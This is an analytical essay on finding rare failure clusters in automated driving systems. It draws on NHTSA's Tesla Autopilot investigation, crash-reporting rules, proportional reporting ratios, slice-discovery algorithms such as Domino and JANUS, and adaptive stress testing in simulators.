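Rare situations are easier to handle if one fix covers many types. Software that reliably avoids any large object in its path can deal with a fire engine, an overturned lorry and a fallen tree without a separate fix for each. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but says it may not be enough. Waymo's experience is less encouraging, because its school-bus repair did not prevent a suspected fault of the same kind at closed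 construction zones.

The failure clusters that investigators have documented occur in situations that are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose a situation comes up once per 100,000 miles and the system fails in 30% of those cases. It would fail about 3,000 times in a billion miles, but a test of 100,000 miles would have only a 26% chance of producing at least one failure.

### What testing does catch

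Testing before release can find clusters that are common or have a high failure rate, and it can put an upper limit on how often the clusters it misses cause failures. If one million random scenes produce no failure of a given kind, the rule of three puts qp, the rate of that failure per scene, below about 3 in a million. A cluster that escapes such a test must be either rare or unlikely to cause a failure in any one encounter. It could still cause up to about six failures a week in a fleet that meets two million scenes a week.

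Tests provide more convincing evidence about frequent kinds of harm. Kalra and Paddock were pessimistic about deaths, but they calculated that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates. By the rule of three, showing that a system causes no more than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would take about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

Testing works best on known failures. Once a developer has recorded a failure, it can test every later release on the same scene for very little money. A single run can be enough if the software fails almost every time, as Ford's cruise control would when approaching a stopped car at 70 mph. Such tests can stop old failures from returning unnoticed, but they don't help find failures that nobody has encountered.

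### Safety cases and monitoring in service

Developers and regulators now combine these tests in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says it checks every new configuration against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and how the company operates it. Crash data from the road then serve as a check on that process.

Waymo deployed the August 2025 release, so it presumably passed those checks. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, also questions the idea behind them. A British military standard defines a safety case as an argument about a system "in a given operating environment", and Koopman asks whether that definition still works when the environment changes and nobody can fully describe it.

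The first global rules for fully automated driving take a similar approach to Waymo's. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June 2026. The draft that a UN working party approved in January requires manufacturers to submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and to demonstrate that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences once the cars are in service, and that the cars must record safety data.

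The UN rules on automated driving do not set a single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Developers therefore have no fixed test to design for, but more depends on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document each simulator's coverage and limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A reviewer could then at least ask whether a simulator reproduces the glare from emergency lights. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

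With monitoring in service, some failures affect the public before the developer knows about them. Releasing software gradually can reduce the number of these failures. Suppose that three failures are enough to reveal a cluster, that the repair then takes four weeks, and that the whole fleet would have six such failures a week. If every car gets the new software at once, there will be about 27 failures before the repair. If only one car in 20 gets it, there will be about four, but the third will happen after about ten weeks instead of a few days. Someone also has to recognise that the three are related, which is harder when the company learns of one from a traffic ticket and another from a car's log.

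## How crash reports revealed the emergency-scene pattern

Teslas had been hitting vehicles at emergency scenes for three and a half years before NHTSA began investigating the crashes as a group in August 2021. Investigators started the preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, with eleven crashes. When they closed the case in April 2024, they had reviewed 956 crashes and no longer described the problem mainly in terms of emergency vehicles.

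### From eleven crashes to sixteen

When the evaluation opened, NHTSA had eleven crashes on file but no public complaints about the problem. It had learned of a twelfth crash by 31 August, when it wrote to Tesla to ask for every complaint, lawsuit, field report and crash report that might involve Autopilot (NHTSA, 2021). It counted any crash in which the system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact.

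For each crash, NHTSA requested the software version, the car's speed, the last warning to the driver and any automatic braking. It asked how many miles each car had driven with Autopilot on. It asked how the software detected flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle, and how well this worked in low light. It also asked twelve other manufacturers about their own Level 2 systems.

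By June 2022, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the list had changed. Investigators dropped a crash in Laguna Beach because the vehicle that the Tesla hit had been parked out of traffic with its lights off. They added six others:

- Three happened after the investigation opened, in Orlando, Petaluma and Desert Center.
- Tesla disclosed two, in Belmont and Mount Pleasant, in its answer to an information request from April 2021.
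- The last, a collision with a police vehicle in Texas in November 2020, came to light in March 2022 through the Standing General Order. NHTSA issued this order in June 2021 to make companies report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving.

The new crashes brought the total to sixteen. Some of them involved crash attenuator trucks, which carry a large cushion at the back to protect road workers, so the category now covered road maintenance as well as emergencies.

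Thirteen of the sixteen crashes had happened before the investigation opened, and NHTSA's first list had missed three of them. Officials usually witness crashes into police cars and fire engines, so these should be among the easiest to learn about. The agency had probably missed a larger share of crashes into ordinary stopped cars.

### What the sixteen crashes had in common

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In those with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car traveling at 70 mph covers more than 800 feet in that time. The Culver City crash was harder to avoid because the fire engine came into view only about three seconds before impact.

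The collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact, which left the driver almost no time to take over. This timing also explains why NHTSA used a 30-second window, since counting only crashes in which Autopilot was still on at impact could have missed many of these.

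Detailed data stored by eleven of the cars showed that none of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash, although the cars had registered every driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no visual or audible reminder to pay attention until the final minute before the crash, and four gave none at all during the last stretch of Autopilot use. The drivers seemed to be doing what the car's monitoring required, but they still did not react to a scene in plain view.

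Investigators then checked whether the same thing happened away from emergency scenes. They chose 191 varied Autopilot crashes that had enough data and seemed typical of the wider set of reports. They excluded 85 that involved outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or had inconclusive evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be that the driver did not respond adequately. In about a quarter, it appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as snow or roads other than limited-access highways. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

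### Widening the search to 956 crashes

NHTSA's next letter to Tesla, in August 2022, focused on driver attention. NHTSA (2022) asked what evidence supported the length of time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, and what role the camera inside the car played. For every crash on an enclosed list, Tesla had to state how many warnings the driver had received, and when. The agency also asked for sworn testimony from lawsuits and any signs that drivers had used devices to defeat the monitoring.

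NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the final crash review. Investigators examined 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using video, data logs and crash recorders. They relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives for another 510 crashes, which Tesla reported under the Standing General Order over the following year, though they had video and logs for some.

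| | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | None |
| Driver turned off automatic steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | None |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

Investigators kept the 467 crashes in the first three rows. Of the 489 they set aside, another vehicle was at fault in 165, the evidence was inconclusive in 131, and Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on in 81. Most of the rest involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system.

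NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, lists the sources of the 467 crashes. The Standing General Order and media reports accounted for 421, Tesla's records for 259, complaints from the public for 12 and manufacturers' reports of deaths and injuries for 10. These figures add up to more than 467 because many crashes came from more than one source. If NHTSA had relied on complaints alone, it would have learned of only 12 of the crashes.

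In 109 of the 143 frontal crashes from the detailed review, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The hazard was therefore visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second.

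Frontal crashes made up 57% of the crashes that NHTSA kept from the first period and 31% of those from the second, while the share involving slippery roads rose from 21% to 43%. NHTSA does not explain the change. Tesla's software may have become better at avoiding obstacles, or the earlier set may have contained more frontal crashes because those had first drawn the agency's attention. Taken separately, the two sets suggest different main weaknesses in Autopilot.

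### From emergency vehicles to driver attention

NHTSA called the investigation "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes" in 2021 and 2022, but closed it under the title "Autopilot System Driver Controls". How Autopilot kept drivers engaged had been one line of inquiry from the start, and it became the subject of the main finding. The agency concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers attentive with a driving system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving.

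The wider search supported this diagnosis. Autopilot crashes of the same kind were not rare away from emergency and maintenance scenes, so flashing lights and oddly parked fire engines could not be the whole problem. If investigators found no more crashes at those scenes later, the sixteen already found would make up less than 8% of the 211 frontal crashes. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. An attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

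But crash data alone could not show that Autopilot made drivers inattentive. Suppose drivers are looking away in 5% of the cases where Autopilot fails to react to an obstacle, and attentive drivers always brake in time. Every crash would then involve an inattentive driver, even though drivers were paying attention in 95% of those cases. Some of NHTSA's other evidence did not have this problem. Drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own test of attention, so that test was inadequate. The agency's staff also drove competing systems, which let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane centring automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's input and then switched automatic steering off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

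That design also helps to explain the 111 crashes in which drivers turned off the steering by accident. Cruise control stayed on, so a driver who had not noticed that the steering was off could drift out of the lane at speed. In the detailed review, 43 of 55 such crashes happened within five seconds of the steering turning off. The slippery-road crashes fit the new diagnosis less well. The cars generally left their lane almost as soon as they lost grip, and even an alert driver may not have been able to prevent the crash. A rule that stopped Autopilot from running on wet roads might have helped more than another warning.

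Looking for emergency vehicles helped identify the cluster of crashes but didn't show how far the problem extended. In October 2021, NHTSA was already asking Tesla about software updates meant to improve detection of emergency lights in low light. Even if those updates had worked perfectly, they would not have helped prevent the crash with a tractor-trailer in Warrenton.

The new name can also mislead, because it refers to driver controls and leaves out the software's failure. A driver has to be attentive only because the software sometimes fails to respond to an obstacle. A Level 4 car has no driver to keep attentive, so the software would have to be repaired. Investigators can avoid both mistakes by recording the situation, the software's failure and the driver's failure separately, then looking for crashes that share only one or two of them.

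### Tesla's position

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but after seven weeks of meetings with the agency it decided on 5 December 2023 to recall about two million cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and leaves the entry for the cause blank. Tesla stressed that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep both hands on the wheel and watch the road. The remedy added more prominent alerts and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked.

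A car can be defective even when the driver is to blame for a crash. NHTSA's view was that misuse can be part of a defect if the manufacturer could have foreseen it from how the system works. A Level 2 system depends on human supervision, so its designers have to plan for lapses in that supervision.

Tesla also argued that Autopilot made driving safer. According to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, the company reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, compared with one per 1.4 million miles for Tesla drivers who were not using it. But Tesla intended Autopilot mainly for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets with or without Autopilot. Even a fair comparison would show only the average crash rate, not how Autopilot performs at emergency scenes.

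### What incident reports leave out

Crash counts alone do not show how often a system fails. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A manufacturer may have more crashes simply because it has more cars. Mileage would allow a comparison of crashes per mile, but calculating how often a system fails at emergency scenes would require the number of scenes its vehicles encountered.

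Manufacturers also learn about crashes in different ways. Teslas send data to the company by mobile connection, while most of the competitors that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 80 and the other of 10. The first will appear to have eight times as many crashes.

heise online's *US authority investigates* gives Tesla's share as 2,308 of the more than 2,600 Level 2 crashes in the US reports. Tesla had the largest fleet of such cars, which accounts for part of this. NHTSA considered the effect of Tesla's data connection too, and concluded that it did not fully explain the difference from other manufacturers.

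Tesla's own data had large gaps. The company mostly received crash data when an explosive charge had fired, for example to inflate an airbag or tighten a seat belt. Only 18% of crashes that US police recorded in 2021 involved an airbag deployment, so many of the milder crashes would have been missing from Tesla's data. Some of the worst could be missing too, because a violent impact can destroy the antenna. NHTSA found crashes that happened with Autopilot on and that Tesla had not learned about through its data connection.

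Publicity also affects the figures. Under the Standing General Order, a company must report a qualifying crash once it learns of it from any source, including the news. A collision with a fire engine is more likely to make the local news than one with a broken-down car, so emergency scenes may have stood out in 2021 partly because people were more likely to hear about them. NHTSA's announcement of the investigation probably made similar crashes more newsworthy.

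Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports after noticing that the company had filed many of them several months or more after the crash. The order had generally allowed one or five days after a company learned of a crash. NHTSA followed up in September with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. Delays of that length can hide a new cluster of crashes, because the first few may not appear together in the data until many more have happened.

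### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of side effects but often do not know how many people took each drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked on this problem with reports from Britain's Yellow Card scheme. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the share among all other drugs. The same calculation works for crashes, as in this invented example:

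| | Hit a parked emergency vehicle | All other crashes | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | A = 30 | B = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other systems | C = 5 | D = 495 | 500 |

PRR = [A ÷ (A + B)] ÷ [C ÷ (C + D)]

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (5 ÷ 500) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Parked emergency vehicles make up three times as large a share of System X's crash reports as of everyone else's, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 3. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, a recent drug-safety study, treats a PRR as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. It is about 5.9 here, so System X meets all three conditions.

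The PRR can be calculated without mileage data, and it does not change when one company reports proportionally more crashes of every kind. If the other manufacturers installed better data connections and reported ten times as many crashes, they would have 50 emergency-vehicle crashes among 5,000 reports. The share would still be 1%, and the PRR would still be 3.

The PRR does not correct for anything that affects the reporting of one kind of crash more than another. If news coverage had tripled the number of X's emergency-vehicle crashes that were reported, then without it there would have been 10 such reports and 970 others. The PRR would have been about 1, so publicity alone would have produced the signal.

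Changes in other kinds of crash also alter the ratio. If a second fault made X slide off wet roads and added 1,000 reports, emergency vehicles would make up only 1.5% of the total, and the PRR would fall to 1.5, below the usual threshold. If X instead became safer in ordinary traffic and halved its other crashes, the ratio would rise to 5.8. X would hit the same number of emergency vehicles in both cases. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which uses the PRR to screen its database, calls the results "Signals of Disproportionate Reporting", a term that describes reporting rather than risk.

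The PRR would have been a weak tool for the Autopilot investigation. Reporting under the Standing General Order had only just begun in 2021, and even by August 2025 all other manufacturers combined had filed only about 300 Level 2 reports. If 1% of those involved parked emergency vehicles, the comparison would depend on about three crashes.

NHTSA said that gaps in Tesla's data made the true crash rate uncertain, and that it had not relied on a simple comparison of report counts. Its investigators instead examined how long each hazard had been visible, whether an attentive driver could have avoided it, and what the car and driver did. Report counts lack these details, so they could have revealed the involvement of emergency vehicles but not the role of driver attention.

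Close reading depends on judgement, though. Investigators already knew each case had ended in a crash when they decided whether it was avoidable, and NHTSA does not report how often two investigators would have classified the same crash the same way. The method is also slow, and the engineering analysis took more than 22 months, against the agency's target of 18.

### Changes to the reporting order in 2025 and 2026

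NHTSA amended the Standing General Order in April 2025, and the new rules took effect on 16 June. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes. For Level 2 systems, a crash qualifies only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle has to be towed, plus some less serious ones each month. A crash that only damages property generally counts if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, but companies must report smaller amounts if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

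The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and routine updates without new information. This makes the data cleaner, but a drop in reports after June 2025 could reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order in this form, asked for approval to continue it for three years and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" that NHTSA did not design for comparing companies. The agency rejected requests to add mileage and near misses because they would make reporting more burdensome and because it can ask for mileage once it starts investigating, as it did with Tesla in 2021 and 2022. But this helps only after someone suspects a problem, and outside researchers cannot use mileage that the agency does not publish.

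Three weeks later, senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require reporting of mileage, fleet sizes and dangerous events without a collision, including incidents around school buses. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) also criticised Tesla's own statistics for Full Self-Driving, which count a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. If a driver took control six seconds before a crash to correct the car's mistake, the statistics would omit that crash. The senators' proposal would fill a gap in reporting that Waymo's school-bus violations had exposed.

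### Grouping crash narratives automatically

NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year, nearly four times as many as its investigators reviewed for the whole Autopilot case. Each includes a short narrative of what happened, and software can help sort these narratives. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) traces the methods from keyword searches through topic models, which look for words that tend to occur together, to language models that answer questions about each narrative. It also describes a study of Kentucky crashes in which a smaller model trained for the task identified secondary crashes better than prompted language models did, and cost far less to run. Secondary crashes follow from an earlier incident, as many collisions at emergency scenes do.

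That approach requires someone to know what to ask. Clustering software can look for groups without being told what they are. *Enhancing Traffic Accident Classifications* (2025) converted German accident descriptions into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and then grouped the similar ones. The grouping ignored the official categories, so the researchers could use it to look for accidents that might be misclassified.

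Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, sorted 2,380 of NHTSA's crash records into four groups using 31 items of information from each record. The groups may reflect how companies report crashes as much as how cars fail. Three consisted mostly of Level 2 Teslas. One of these three stood out partly for airbag deployments, missing details and reports sent through the car's data connection. These features seem to describe Tesla's reporting system more than a driving problem.

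Palit and colleagues then searched each group for features that occurred together unusually often. They measured this with lift, which is similar to the PRR and compares a feature's share in one set of records with its share in the whole group. The highest lift, 13.26, linked reports by the robotaxi company Zoox with Toyotas, which shows only that Zoox was driving Toyotas. They ignored any combination found in less than 5% of a group's records, or about 30 crashes in a group of average size, so all sixteen of NHTSA's emergency-scene crashes together would have fallen below the cutoff.

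In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used NHTSA's reports on automated driving to create simulator tests. They began with 2,295 crashes and dropped 384 because the companies had withheld the narratives. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce those easily. They sorted the remaining 235 into 20 groups and created one test for each group. The filter is sensible for a first experiment, but it removes every crash into a stopped or parked vehicle.

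*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a trial in which software sorted 1,500 dashcam recordings of crashes and near misses involving human drivers into groups such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes. The groups closely matched an existing US government classification. This suggests that they make sense, but finding categories that experts already use is easier than finding a new one.

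Public narratives limit what even good software can find. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential, and according to the senators' letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly does so. The first version of a report may also come from someone who knows little more than that an airbag went off. A narrative may well mention a fire engine, but it is much less likely to record that the driver could have seen it for eight seconds, which NHTSA's investigators had to get from the video.

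## Algorithms that search for failure clusters

NHTSA's investigators and the software that sorts crash narratives both start from crashes that have already happened. Two families of algorithms can look for failures before a crash. Slice discovery searches a system's test results for groups of examples on which the system does badly. Simulator search creates new situations and adjusts them to make failure more likely. It needs a realistic simulator but no record of past failures.

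### Grouping errors with Domino

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 10,000 photographs labelled only "vehicle", and most of the vehicles it misses are fire engines. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method for finding hidden groups like this one.

The first step converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which embed images and text in the same space, so the embedding of a fire engine photograph should be close to the embedding of the words "fire engine".

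The second step fits a mixture model, which treats each example as if it came from one of several unknown groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. The algorithm looks for the groups that maximise

sum over examples i of log [ sum over groups j of P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

Here z is the embedding, y is the true label, and ŷ is the system's prediction. The developer chooses γ. When γ is zero, the model groups images by appearance alone, and higher values give more weight to the kind of error.

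In this invented example, the model has found two groups:

| | Ordinary vehicles | Fire engines parked at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 99% | 1% |
| Detector finds the vehicle | 99% | 40% |
| Detector misses it | 1% | 60% |

Another photograph has an embedding that is 20 times as likely in the fire-engine group as in the other. When γ is zero, the odds that it belongs in the fire-engine group are (0.01 × 20) ÷ 0.99, or about 0.2, a probability of 17%. When γ is one, the detector's result counts too. The probability then rises to 92% if the detector missed the vehicle and falls to 8% if it found it, so two nearly identical photographs can end up in different groups.

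The developer can then rank the groups by the gap between true labels and predictions. Every image contains a vehicle, so the gap is 60 percentage points for the fire engines and one point for the rest.

In the third step, Domino describes the group in words. It averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best match for a group of fire engines might be just "vehicle", because fire engines have much in common with other vehicles.

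### Scores against planted errors

Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings with known ones, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, a model did badly on a particular group of examples because the group was rare, because a cue the model relied on did not hold there, or because many of the examples were mislabeled.

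Domino found the planted group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. However, a simple baseline that sorted examples by true label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model when a misleading cue in photographs caused the failures.

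These scores probably overstate how well Domino would find a dangerous driving situation. The rarest planted groups made up 1% of their class, while the situation in the earlier hypothetical example made up 0.01% of all scenes.

### Whether people can use the groups

A developer still has to look at a group and work out what is wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could do this. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then showed 15 computer science students groups of its errors. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and others were random samples.

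For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then checked the network's accuracy on a sample of images that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
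|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a group was easy to describe. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. The fire-engine example suggests that this is because the mixture model tends to select images that the detector got wrong, so it can gather a neat set of missed fire engines while leaving out many that the detector found. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection misled the students.

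Three of the students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. A developer should therefore test a description on new images before spending money on a repair.

### Language models that propose descriptions

Newer methods often reverse the order, so that a language model proposes descriptions first and the algorithm then tests them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Apple, uses a language model to list conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and takes further ideas from image captions. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description only if errors become more common as the score rises.

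This test confirmed that detectors confused trucks with similar-looking dumpsters. It rejected "very distant cars" as a failure cluster because the errors followed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to decide whether they formed a cluster.

To evaluate GH-ESD, three researchers examined the errors of several vision models on about 12,000 images and defined 42 weaknesses, half for object detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these weaknesses. For each detection weakness, the researchers checked the ten objects GH-ESD ranked as the best matches. On average, 73% were correct matches, compared with 63% for HiBug2, an earlier method that searches combinations of tags.

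GH-ESD also produced far fewer descriptions to read than HiBug2. It gave 102, of which 74% related to a known weakness, and they covered 90% of the known weaknesses. HiBug2 gave 3,666 combinations, of which 36% were relevant, and they covered 71% of the known weaknesses. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed GH-ESD's descriptions and judged their relevance, so its errors could have affected both steps.

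Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. It scored 62% using only ideas from that knowledge and 21% using only ideas from image captions. It may therefore be better at confirming difficulties that people already know about than at finding strange ones. The benchmark can't show whether this is true, because the researchers replaced the models' outputs with correct answers outside the 42 weaknesses, so a method would get no credit for finding another one.

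A separate language model can also give a plausible but wrong explanation of an error. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with models that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose an answer. For example, a skin-lesion model might predict "asymmetry" before "melanoma". CB-SLICE groups errors that involve the same mistaken concepts, then changes one concept at a time to measure which ones define the group. Konforti and colleagues report that it recovers known biases better than earlier methods. However, it works only on models built this way and can't name a concept missing from the model's list.

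A person can also guide the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that selects examples, has a person judge whether they belong to the suspected group, and uses the answers to refine the group. The researchers tried it on software that detects toxic text.

### Patterns that arise by chance

An algorithm that tries thousands of descriptions will find some with high error rates by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. It starts with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels to create decoys, which have no real connection to the errors. For any threshold, it estimates

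share of false findings = (L ÷ K) × D ÷ R

L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R and D are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose difference in error rate is at or above the threshold. If six of 10 real properties and four of 200 decoys pass, we would expect about 0.2 real properties to have passed by chance, or 3% of the six. JANUS accepts up to 10%, then uses separate examples to check the properties that passed.

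Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, had to look up codes in linked tables. The model failed on 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed that pattern and five more, most of them closely related. It confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, although an older algorithm, SliceLine, found groups with high error rates there.

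The two benchmark results don't show that the model's errors were random. In simulations with similar sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations. With a small test set, developers have to accept either many false alarms or many missed clusters.

One way to check a suspected failure pattern is to collect more data on it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a language-model agent to propose behaviours and write new queries to test them. The agent must commit to a statistical test for each proposed behaviour before it generates any queries, so it cannot choose a test that suits the results.

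Other recent methods also create new tests instead of searching old ones. *FailureAtlas* (2025) explores prompts for text-to-image systems. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a questioner that adapts its questions to a particular model's weaknesses. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model questions a small one and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses. This process found weaknesses in categories missing from the initial list, including gibberish arithmetic. All of these methods can give a new test directly to the system, but a self-driving car needs a whole traffic scene that reacts to what it does, which usually means a simulator.

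### Adaptive stress testing

Testers can easily produce a collision in a simulator by making another car swerve into the test car at the last moment, but they learn little about the software under test from such a crash. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) treat the search as a sequential decision problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward.

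- The state is the condition of the whole simulation at one moment, including the test vehicle and everything around it.
- The action is a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading, a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. A probability model specifies how likely each disturbance is.
- The reward depends on how the run ends and how likely the disturbances were:

reward = E, if the run ends in a failure

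reward = −d, if it ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing

reward = log P(disturbance | state), at every earlier step

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable one earns the most. In this invented example, each run has three disturbances and E is 100:

| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of natural logs | Final reward | Total |
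|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash, passing 3 metres away | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | −3 | −5.1 |
| Crash after three moderate sensor errors | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −6.9 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Crash after one extreme swerve | 0.5, 0.5, 0.00001 | −12.9 | 100 | 87.1 |

The crash with moderate sensor errors scores highest, and it is the one engineers most need to know about. The failure reward, E, has to be large enough, because if it were zero, the uneventful run would score highest and the algorithm would learn to avoid crashes.

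The search treats the tested software as a black box. Lee and colleagues' version needs only to control the simulator's random numbers and receive the probability of each step, whether a failure occurred, and how close the run came to one. An outside tester could therefore run the search without seeing a company's code.

Another version of the search runs two systems side by side and looks for situations where only one fails. It would be a good way to compare Waymo's August 2025 release with the previous one. But the simulator would need school buses with working stop arms, and someone would have to define driving past an extended stop arm as a failure.

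*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended adaptive stress testing from aircraft to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, produced failures that were more likely to occur than those produced by the original tree search. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to maritime systems.

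### Dense reinforcement learning

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate how often they happen. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues set out to estimate that frequency faster. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous moves around a test car at selected moments, then used importance sampling to convert the results into a crash rate for normal traffic.

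Training such cars is hard because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from those moments. Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined up the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. In one experiment, the network learned to cause crashes after they removed 99.3% of the time steps, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

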